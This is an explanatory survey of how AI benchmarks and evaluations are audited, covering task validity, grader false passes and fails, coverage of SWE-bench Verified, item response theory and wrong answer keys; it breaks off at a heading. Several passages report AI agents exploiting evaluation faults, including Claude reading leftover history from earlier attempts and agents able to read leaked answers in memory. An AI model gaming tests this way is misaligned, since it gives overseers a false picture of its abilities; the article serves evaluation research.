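# Auditing the tasks, criteria and scoring rubrics used to measure AI skills

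## What a test of an AI skill consists of and what an audit checks

An AI evaluation gives an AI system tasks and scores its work to measure a skill, such as repairing software or answering medical questions. A benchmark is an evaluation that its makers have published in fixed form so that anyone can compare many systems on it. An audit is a systematic check of whether an evaluation's tasks, criteria and scoring measure what they are supposed to measure. Auditors use AI systems mainly as a source of evidence about the evaluation, because the systems' failures and odd successes often show where it is faulty.

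*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon, the ability of interest, and it also examines the claim that the benchmark's makers draw from the result. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct. The claim that a high GSM8K score shows a model can reason depends on all three parts.

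### One task, from skill to score

Many current evaluations test agents, AI systems that work through many steps using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a hypothetical task in which an agent must fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

The task is based on a description of the skill, here perhaps "fixing security faults in existing code". If the description is vague, nobody can tell whether the login task belongs in the test. Psychologists use the word "construct" for the attribute that a test is meant to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to define the construct precisely before they choose any benchmark, and to state what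 they leave out.

The next part of a test is its instructions, which must state everything the grader will check but often do not. Anthropic's guide describes a fault in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which the instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it in one particular place. An agent can then fail through no fault of its own. The mismatch can be tiny. *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, published by The Decoder, describes a coding task whose instructions specified a single space while the hidden test required two. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes.

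The agent works in an environment, which for the login task would be a copy of the code, some tools and a computer to run them on. Faults in the environment can raise or lower a score. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history left over from earlier attempts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar leak in KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, which left the correct results in the chip's memory where an agent could read them. The paper also cites the opposite fault in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, where limits on the number of requests stopped agents from finishing their work.

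An evaluation needs a standard for judging the result. The login task has two automated tests, one for an empty password and one for a missing password value. It also has a rubric, a written list of criteria, for the quality of the code. A standard can contradict the instructions. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that in several of its tasks it had told agents to reach a stated threshold, but the scoring required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

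A grader then applies the standard. It may be a person, a program or a large language model, known as an LLM judge. Programs are cheap to run and consistent, but they can reject correct answers written in a slightly different form. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model at first scored 42% on the benchmark. The score rose to 95% after a researcher at the company fixed this and other faults, but part of the gain came from a less restrictive scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools.

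Last, the evaluators combine many verdicts into one number. An agent may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so the result depends heavily on the rule for combining attempts. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task and gets three tries, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A reader who does not know which rule the evaluators used could badly misjudge the agent.

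Zhu and colleagues reduce this sequence to two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. Unclear instructions or an environment that leaks answers can violate task validity, while an inaccurate grader violates outcome validity.

### Validity and reliability

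Validity, a term from educational testing, is the degree to which a score supports the claim about a skill that people base on it. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, not to the test itself. The same benchmark can therefore be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) contrasts accuracy on linear algebra textbook questions, which an evaluator can measure directly, with "mathematical reasoning", which no one can measure directly. A claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

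Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scoring of the same work gives the same result. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise the classical theory, which splits each observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

Reliability is then the variance of T divided by the variance of X, which is the share of the variance in scores that is not due to noise. Evaluators can increase it by adding tasks. If a test has reliability ρ, a version k times as long, built from equivalent tasks, has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Quadrupling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.5 therefore raises its reliability to 0.8.

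However, adding tasks of the same kind does not improve validity. The "true score" (T) in this theory is only the average score a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the test. A fault that recurs in every repetition becomes part of T, so no reliability statistic can detect it.

τ-bench, in which agents handle customer requests such as changes to airline tickets, provides a small example. Its makers included some requests that an agent ought to refuse, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returns nothing but empty responses. Doing nothing counted as a correct refusal, and this agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Run it again and it will do nothing again, and any two people applying the same rule will agree on the score. The measurement is about as reliable as a measurement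 can be, and it supports no claim whatever about customer service. Reliability is still necessary, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out, since a score that changes from one scoring to the next cannot support much of a claim either.

Construct underrepresentation, one of two major threats to validity that Messick named, means that a test is too narrow and leaves out part of the skill. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from its questions reveals little about how well a model solves problems with harder arithmetic.

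Construct-irrelevant variance means the score depends on something other than the skill. It can make a test too hard, as when a science examination demands so much reading that weak readers fail it even if they know the science. It can also make a test too easy, as when the format gives away clues or some test-takers already know a reading passage that was meant to be new to them. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data, is the AI equivalent of already knowing the passage. Messick described this variance as "reliable", so rerunning a test does not expose it.

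People disagree about what counts as irrelevant, and Messick called the question tricky and contentious. Skill in explaining mathematics may be a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it is part of the broader ability that some schools want to teach. AI researchers have a similar disagreement about answer formats. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a specific format, which can be difficult for a model, and they recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries. Zhu and colleagues count a failure to follow a stated format as a real failure, because users often set such requirements too. Both positions are defensible. An auditor can choose between them only by consulting the description of the skill, and has little basis for choosing if that description is vague.

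### False passes and false fails

A grader can get a verdict wrong in two ways. It can fail good work (a false fail), which lowers the score, or pass bad or incomplete work (a false pass), which raises the score.

Both can happen in the same test, and then they partly cancel. Suppose that a share p of a system's work is good, that the grader fails a share a of the good work, and that it passes a share b of the bad work. The observed score is

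s = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If 60 of 100 solutions are good, a = 10% and b = 15%, the grader wrongly fails six good solutions and wrongly passes six bad ones. The score is still 60, so an auditor who checked only the total would miss all twelve errors.

The same error rates also shrink the measured gap between systems. With this grader, a system whose work is good 90% of the time would score 82.5%, and one whose work is good 20% of the time would score 30%. The true gap of 70 points would appear as 52.5. A perfect system would score only 90%. As systems improve, false fails make up more of the grader's errors because there is more good work to reject and less bad work to pass.

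The formula assumes that the grader treats all systems alike. METR's threshold fault violated this assumption because it penalized the models that followed instructions, and such a fault can reverse a ranking. Other faults occur outside the grader. When an environment runs out of memory and the agent never finishes, the grader correctly records a failure, but the score still understates the agent's skill.

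Whether a verdict is wrong can depend on which skill the task is meant to measure. In a flight-booking task on τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and was marked as failing, although Anthropic judged its solution better for the customer than the one the benchmark accepted. This is a false fail if the skill is serving the customer, but the grader may have been right if the skill is applying the policy as the airline meant it.

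### Who audits, and why

Researchers were finding faults in test data well before AI agents existed. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined tests in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the second sentences had fallen into habits, such as adding "not" to produce a contradiction. A simple classifier that never saw the premise labelled about 67% of one dataset (SNLI) and 53% of another (MultiNLI) correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Models could exploit this fault even if every label was correct. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a harder test on which models that see only the second sentence do poorly. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning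 Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined the labels in ten standard test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, crowd workers checked them, and about half of the flagged labels proved wrong. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, and it was about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark. Correcting the errors did not change the ranking of models, but by the paper's calculations, a modest rise in the share of mislabelled images would have put a smaller model ahead of a larger one.

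Several groups audit AI benchmarks. Builders can check their own work before release. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark then in development, and cut its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. AI laboratories audit the benchmarks on which they report results, as OpenAI did in 2026 with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. They can draw on many attempts by strong models, but they have a commercial interest in how their own models score. Independent evaluators include METR, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which increasingly reads the transcripts of its own tests because a bug in a task can make an agent look less able than it is. Academic researchers tend to compare many benchmarks at once. Of the ten agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven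 had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

These auditors do not yet share a settled method. The US standards agency NIST introduced draft guidance in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, writing that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The international network's guide, published in July, tells evaluators to inspect test items by hand where they can and to compare any automated grader with human judgements on a representative sample.

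Accurate scoring matters most when a score informs a decision about whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes accurate measurement as "important for sound deployment and safety decisions", including decisions under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, explains that the ability to complete software engineering work unaided was then a key component of one of the framework's risk levels. In such a test, a false fail is more dangerous than a false pass because it can hide a capability that should trigger safeguards. A false pass is the greater risk for a company deciding whether to give an agent real work.

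Regulators have begun to rely on benchmark scores too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission note that the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. They argue that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models. The code of practice that accompanies the Act already requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over from the test to real conditions) and reproducibility.

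## Whether the tasks cover the skill

A typical benchmark result is that a model answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* points out that almost nobody cares about those particular questions. People report the score because they expect it to carry over to other work, which is reasonable only if the tasks are a fair sample of the skill. Psychologists call this property content validity, and an auditor can check much of it without running a model.

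The auditor first writes a definition of the skill that is exact enough to tell whether a given task belongs to it, then splits the skill into parts, assigns every task to a part, and counts the tasks in each. Some parts may have no tasks, so the score doesn't measure them, and others may have far too many. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found that biology questions far outnumber those on physics, chemistry and geography in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, so a model that knows biology well can look good at science in general. The paper recommends reporting a measure of this imbalance next to the accuracy.

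The arithmetic behind the problem is simple. If a share w₁ of the tasks tests the first part of the skill and a system solves a share s₁ of them, and so on for the other parts, the overall score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

The benchmark's makers set the weights w when they collect the tasks, often without intending to. The auditor has to compare these weights with the ones that the claim about the skill implies.

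### A coverage map of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. An agent receives a project's code from before a problem was fixed, along with the users' report of the problem, and must write a patch. Automated tests then check that the problem is gone and that existing features still work. Companies often cite the score as evidence of skill in software engineering. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) examined what the tasks contain. Their figures can be used to see which parts of that skill the tasks cover.

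| Feature of the tasks | How the 500 tasks divide |
|---|---|
| Kind of work | Bug fixes 87%, new features 9%, restructuring of existing code 4% |
| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Under 15 minutes 39%, 15 minutes to 1 hour 52%, 1 to 4 hours 8%, over 4 hours three tasks |
| Source | Django, a web framework, nearly half; the five largest projects over 80%; the five smallest about 8% |
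| Age | Half from 2020 or earlier |
| Programming language | Python only |

An agent that could only fix bugs could still score 87%, because bug fixes make up 87% of the benchmark's tasks. An agent that solved 90% of bug fixes, 40% of feature requests and 30% of restructuring tasks would score about 83%. For a team whose work is 50% bug fixes, 35% features and 15% restructuring, the same agent would succeed about 64% of the time. The team could reweight the benchmark's results to match its own work, but only 20 of the 500 tasks (4%) involve restructuring, and a success rate near 50% on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

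The benchmark omits other parts of the skill. It has no tasks in other programming languages and none from private code, which models are less likely to have seen in training. It does not test system design or work from vague requests. Its tests also do not check whether a patch is readable and suits the project, and maintainers reject some code that passes.

Brand and Denain trace much of this to how the makers selected tasks. The makers kept only accepted changes that also altered the projects' tests, which favours small, isolated bugs. Human annotators then discarded more than two-thirds of the candidates they reviewed, including those with unclear descriptions. Cleaning up a benchmark this way makes the scoring fairer, but it also removes the ambiguity that engineers deal with every day.

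Some entries in the map are uncertain because the times are annotators' estimates. When METR had engineers attempt four tasks from the under-15-minutes group, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, but these results are a reason not to rely heavily on them.

Auditors can also disagree about whether a feature of the tasks is a flaw. For example, some of the benchmark's problem descriptions suggest a fix. Aleithan and colleagues, in an earlier analysis, called this "solution leak" and thought it made the benchmark unrealistically easy. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often suggest fixes and many projects ask for them. Brand and Denain are right if the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles bug reports as they arrive, but a test of diagnosing bugs from symptoms alone would have to exclude such tasks.

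Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that AI can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects unaided. This ability is useful but much narrower than software engineering. Even this conclusion assumes that the tasks are sound. Before the larger audits of 2026, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

### How benchmark makers choose their tasks

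Bean and colleagues looked for such weaknesses across the field. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out articles that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of those. For each article, one reviewer with relevant expertise then answered a fixed list of questions about how it defined the skill, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and how it supported its claims.

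To check the coding, the team had second reviewers assess a random sample of 46 articles. They measured agreement with a kappa statistic, which subtracts the agreement expected from guessing. For a question with q possible answers on which reviewers agree a share A of the time, it is

κ = (A − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

The average agreement score between reviewers was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, this would mean that two reviewers agreed about 76% of the time. The review's percentages are therefore approximate, but the patterns are large enough to hold despite a fair amount of disagreement.

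Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the skill they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were for skills whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". That leaves about 41% of the articles with a definition that most researchers would accept. In 61.2% of the articles, the skill combined several abilities, and a coverage map matters most for skills of this kind.

Many benchmark makers used whatever tasks were at hand, which is called convenience sampling. It was the only sampling method in 12.3% of the articles and one of several in another 27.0%. In 42.6% of the articles, the benchmark reused data from existing benchmarks, so it could inherit their gaps. Only 17.1% drew any tasks at random from a defined range, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% gave some evidence that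 the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, among them some of the most widely quoted. It ends with eight recommendations, each with a checklist for builders:

1. Define the skill precisely, say what the definition excludes, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that skill, and test any other demands of the tasks separately.
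3. Choose tasks that represent the full range of the skill, for example by sampling at random or from each part in turn.
4. When reusing data, document where it came from, report its weaknesses and compare results with the original.
5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and by keeping some tasks private.
6. Compare models statistically, with a justified number of tasks and a stated uncertainty.
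7. Analyse the errors to see whether models fail for lack of the skill or for some other reason.
8. Justify each step from the definition to the tasks, the metric and the final claim.

Bean and colleagues applied the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They suggest labelling every problem with how much reading comprehension and logical reasoning it requires, because GSM8K's makers attribute its difficulty to a combination of the two. The problems also require arithmetic. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark, so scores can differ depending on whether a model has one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but a weaker basis for claims about logical reasoning.

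### Inferring the skill from many models' answers

A coverage map depends on someone's judgement of what each task requires. Statistical methods start instead from a table of which models answered which questions correctly. If two questions draw on the same ability, models that get one right will tend to get the other right. An auditor can look for the smallest number of hidden abilities, called factors or dimensions, that would produce the pattern in the table.

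Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does this question by question. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a multiple-choice question correctly is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing right, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. With five answer options, c is 0.2, and a model whose ability matches the difficulty has a 60% chance of success. The multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and each question a separate discrimination for each ability. A question that discriminates strongly on one ability and hardly at all on another mostly measures the first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same theory to help find wrong answer keys.

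*BenchMIRT*, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, applies the multidimensional version to 100 language models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety. The researchers did not give the program these labels, but it found two main dimensions, which they identified as safety and general reasoning. The same two appeared each time they repeated the analysis.

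Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but some did not. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Evaluators usually group it with safety tests, but its scores followed general reasoning much more closely than safety. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, and a model can get it wrong because of age bias or because it loses track of who did what.

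Scores on WMDP, which covers dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also correlated with reasoning ability, but negatively. This is because in that safety suite a model scores well on WMDP if it refuses to provide the knowledge or doesn't have it, which means a model can look safe just because it lacks the knowledge.

Different questions within one benchmark can also measure different things. In WildJailbreak, scores on the harmful prompts tracked safety, while scores on the harmless prompts, which test for needless refusals, were more closely tied to general reasoning. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Scores on most of its questions tracked safety, but scores on its requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, did so much less. These results suggest that a single average hides what changed when a score goes up. Ai2 does not conclude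 that the benchmarks are faulty, since a mixed benchmark can still be useful.

Other work supports the general finding but not the exact number of dimensions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models and found that three factors explain most of the differences between models. Safety appears as one dimension when the analysis also includes reasoning tests, but splits into several when those tests are left out. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench alone. It compared the structure of the real answers with the structure of random tables that had the same pass rates, and rejected the idea that a single ability underlies the whole benchmark. It also found that the statistics did not show what the additional dimensions represent. People have to name them by reading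 the questions, much as they would for a coverage map.

The estimates can also be unstable. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard tools were designed for human examinations, which have many test-takers and relatively few questions. AI benchmarks usually have many questions and few models, and the models' abilities often fall into clusters. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted two and three dimensions to 15 smaller benchmarks and found that most of the fits did not settle on a stable answer. BenchMIRT has far more questions, but still only 100 models.

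### Separating ability from model size

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a statistical analysis may find a "general ability" that mostly reflects size. The master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to separate ability from size. Kearns, who also co-wrote the 445-article review, used public leaderboard scores for 4,395 models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles in logic, language and common sense.

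The usual factor model is

B = LF + E

where B is the table of scores, F holds each model's hidden abilities, L records how much each group of tasks depends on each ability, and E is error specific to a group of tasks. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" makes the abilities in F depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. It also replaces the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because scores cannot fall far below the guessing rate or rise above 100%.

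In the usual model, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance and correlated with model size. In the new model, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning steps and a feel for meaning, as in detecting sarcasm, and the third as keeping track of a situation over many steps.

The S-shaped curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, although Kearns credits the improvement to the proper treatment of size. In the thesis's own comparisons, a version with the curve and no information about size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). Adding size did improve two standard measures that reward good fit and penalise complexity.

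The new model also predicted scores on task groups left out of the analysis. Its error was lower than an existing method's on 12 of the 19 groups, and lower on average (1.156 against 1.473). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap in the averages comes from a single group, which concerns sequences of events. The thesis makes a good case that analysts should account for size, but it does not yet give auditors a dependable way to measure validity.

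Statistical analysis of the answers cannot reveal that a benchmark has no tasks on part of a skill, such as system design. It can also make two distinct skills look like one if every model that is good at the first is good at the second. An auditor therefore needs the coverage map even when the statistics are sound.

### Rewording tasks to see whether scores hold

A model may also solve a task as written but fail when it is reworded. In a perturbation audit, the auditor edits the tasks and checks how the model's results change. Some edits change only the presentation, such as rephrasing a question or relabelling the options, and should leave the score about the same. Others change a fact the answer depends on, and should change the model's answer. If the results depend on the presentation and not on the facts that determine the answer, the score is poor evidence of the skill.

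Such audits have found problems. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the originals had leaked into the models' training data. The method avoids the expense of new human labels, but an edit meant to be neutral can make a question harder, and the audit's own software can produce errors.

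Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented the second danger by publishing the errors in their own work. They audited five safety benchmarks using two small open models and 200 questions from each benchmark. Their main statistic compares the average change in score after an edit to the substance (Δ_attribute) with the changes after edits to the format and the phrasing (Δ_format and Δ_semantic), ignoring the direction of change:

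ratio = |Δ_attribute| / max(|Δ_format|, |Δ_semantic|, 0.01)

A high ratio is supposed to mean that the model responds more to substance than to surface. The 0.01 prevents division by zero. But any bug that keeps the surface edits from taking effect shrinks the denominator and makes the result look better. Li and colleagues sort the failures into five classes.

One edit relabelled the answer options. The team had updated one part of the software to use the new labels, but the part that did the scoring built its own version of each question without them. As a result, none of these edits reached the model on BBQ or on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A check on the updated part alone would have put the failure rate at 0.2% on TruthfulQA and 1.8% on BBQ, and the unchanged scores would have looked like evidence that the model was robust.

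**The software cannot read some answers.** An early version of the audit used a text-matching rule to extract the chosen option from a model's reply. For one model on TruthfulQA, the rule could extract an option from only 44% of replies and counted the rest as wrong. Edits to the format changed how many replies the rule could match, so the audit's results partly reflected the rule itself.

The scoring software departed from the benchmark's own method on both CrowS-Pairs and TruthfulQA. CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the software treated the more stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype. On TruthfulQA, the software listed the correct answers first, which rewarded any model that tended to choose early options, and one model received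 a perfect score.

The team introduced the third scoring error while repairing the relabelling bug. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful text, the new scorer looked for two answer words among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the scorer defaulted to the more common label. Surface edits then had no effect on the score, while edits to the substance appeared to change it by 0.2 only because the correct label had changed. The formula above then gives a ratio of 20, which looks impressive but has nothing to do with the model. The team noticed the error only when they inspected the probabilities behind individual scores.

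**Uncertainty estimates that break up pairs.** The audit estimated its margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of questions. Each original question and its edited version should be drawn together, because the audit measures the difference between them. An early version of the audit drew them separately, which distorts the margin of error. The evidence for this class is the weakest, since the team had no direct comparison of the two methods on the same data.

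**The ratio does not suit BBQ.** Swapping one social group for another should make no difference to a fair model on BBQ, whereas on TruthfulQA a competent model should change its answer when the substance changes. One model's BBQ score did not change at all under such swaps, but the model answered only 34% of the three-option questions correctly, about the rate of guessing. The ratio therefore cannot distinguish a fair model from one that does not understand the questions. BenchMIRT found the same ambiguity in BBQ by another method.

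Li and colleagues then set six conditions for a result to count as confirmed, including checks that edits reach the scorer and that the model beats guessing on the original questions. Of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, three did not suit the method, three relied on unvalidated scorers, two failed a numerical check, and two remained exploratory. None could have counted as confirmed, because the team had not fully implemented two of the conditions. The study therefore does not show whether the five benchmarks are valid, and with two models it cannot show how common such bugs are elsewhere. It does show that each bug can occur in practice and still produce plausible numbers.

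The team asks auditors to publish a log of every error they find, with the misleading number it produced, the corrected number, and whether the error arose during a repair. In a related precaution, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, checked every benchmark for 15 kinds of failure and recorded separately whether each occurred and how much it changed the score. The auditors could not always measure the effect, because nobody could reconstruct the settings behind some of the original results.

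## Wrong answer keys and how answer patterns expose them

When a model's answer differs from the reference answer or the multiple-choice answer key, the grader marks the model wrong. Sometimes the model was right, and an auditor who investigates these cases usually finds one of three faults.

An answer key may be plainly wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) examines MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The key to one virology question lists sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

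A question may also have several defensible answers. MMLU's law questions assume US law without mentioning it, and some of its medical questions ask for rankings that vary by place and year.

The answer key may be right but the grader too strict. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a GSM8K problem where the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The team inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions as scored on HELM, a public leaderboard, and found that about 30 were faulty, about 28 of them because of grading faults of this kind. An auditor who reads only the questions and the key will miss these grading faults, because they show up only in the models' answers.

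A wrong answer key needs to be corrected and an overly strict grader loosened, but an ambiguous question has to be rewritten or dropped. Gema and colleagues therefore had reviewers check, in a fixed order, whether the question and its options are clear, whether exactly one option is right, and whether the key lists that option.

Many of these faults come from careless copying. In MMLU's college chemistry section, some questions ran over several lines in the original, and the conversion turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D. A Thai exam question asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but text-recognition software misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, so the options no longer included the right answer. Errors also spread when builders reuse old questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* traces mistakes in later benchmarks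 back to GSM8K and to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

### How wrong keys compress scores

Suppose a share w of the keys in a four-option test is wrong, and a model truly knows the answers to a share p of the questions. Where the key is wrong, the model gets credit only if it makes a mistake and happens to choose the keyed option. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, its score is

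s = (1 − w)p + w(1 − p)/3

If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that is truly right 95% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05/3, or about 85.7%. A model that is right 60% of the time scores about 55.3%. The gap between them shrinks from 35 points to about 30.

If 10% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%. A model that scores clearly higher must be matching the wrong keys more often than chance would explain.

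Faulty questions distort the scores of strong models the most. A model that is right 99% of the time would be marked wrong on 10.9% of the questions, and about nine in ten of those answers would be correct. Its rank among other strong models then depends largely on the faulty questions. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K, in which about 5% of the questions turned out to be invalid. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after that revision.

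The formula is optimistic in one respect, because a wrong key is often a popular misconception. If both models in the example always chose the keyed option when they erred on a miskeyed question, they would score 86% and 58%, and the gap would shrink to 28 points.

### MMLU-Redux and the cost of reading everything

Fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects by hand, looking up the original source where they could. Gema and colleagues published the result as MMLU-Redux. More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error. The estimate for the whole benchmark was 6.49%, which differs because the subjects vary in size. This estimate includes unclear questions as well as wrong keys.

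The error rate varied widely between subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and about 30% had a wrong key. Three annotators rechecked five of the worst subjects and agreed fairly well on which questions were faulty, with kappa values from 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic.

The paper reports that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th to first in virology once the faulty questions were removed. This overstates the change because the two ranks come from different lists. The model ranked 16th on a leaderboard of more than 50 models, then tied with three others for first in a list of ten, based on about 43 questions. The change in scores is more informative, since the best models rose from about 60% to over 90%.

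The project left more than 8,000 MMLU questions unread. Checking a large benchmark this way takes many specialists, so later auditors have looked for ways to decide which questions to read first.

### Finding suspects in a table of answers

Auditors can often narrow the search for wrong answer keys with results they already have. They arrange the results in a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and enter a 1 where the model's answer matches the key and a 0 elsewhere. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* is a public table of this kind, with 71 models and 13,868 MMLU questions.

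The auditors then compare each column with the models' overall scores. On a sound question, strong models should do better than weak ones. On a question with a wrong key, the strong models choose the truly correct option and get a 0, while weak models scatter over the options and some land on the keyed one. Five invented models illustrate the pattern:

| Model's overall score | Question with a right key | Question with a wrong key |
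|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The item-total correlation is the correlation between a question's column and the overall scores. It is 0.87 for the sound question and −0.35 for the other. An auditor can sort a benchmark's questions by this number and read the lowest first.

Item response theory, which BenchMIRT used to separate abilities, fits a curve to each question instead. The two-parameter version leaves out the guessing term c:

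P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

"Correct" here means only that the answer matches the key. As before, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of matching the key. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and one that is one unit below has a 27% chance.

If a is −1, these two figures swap, and better models are less likely to match the key. Difficulty alone does not produce this pattern. A question that is merely hard has a high b, but a stays positive because the best models still do better on it than the rest. A negative a suggests that the strong models are giving a correct answer that the key does not reflect.

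### What experts found among the suspects
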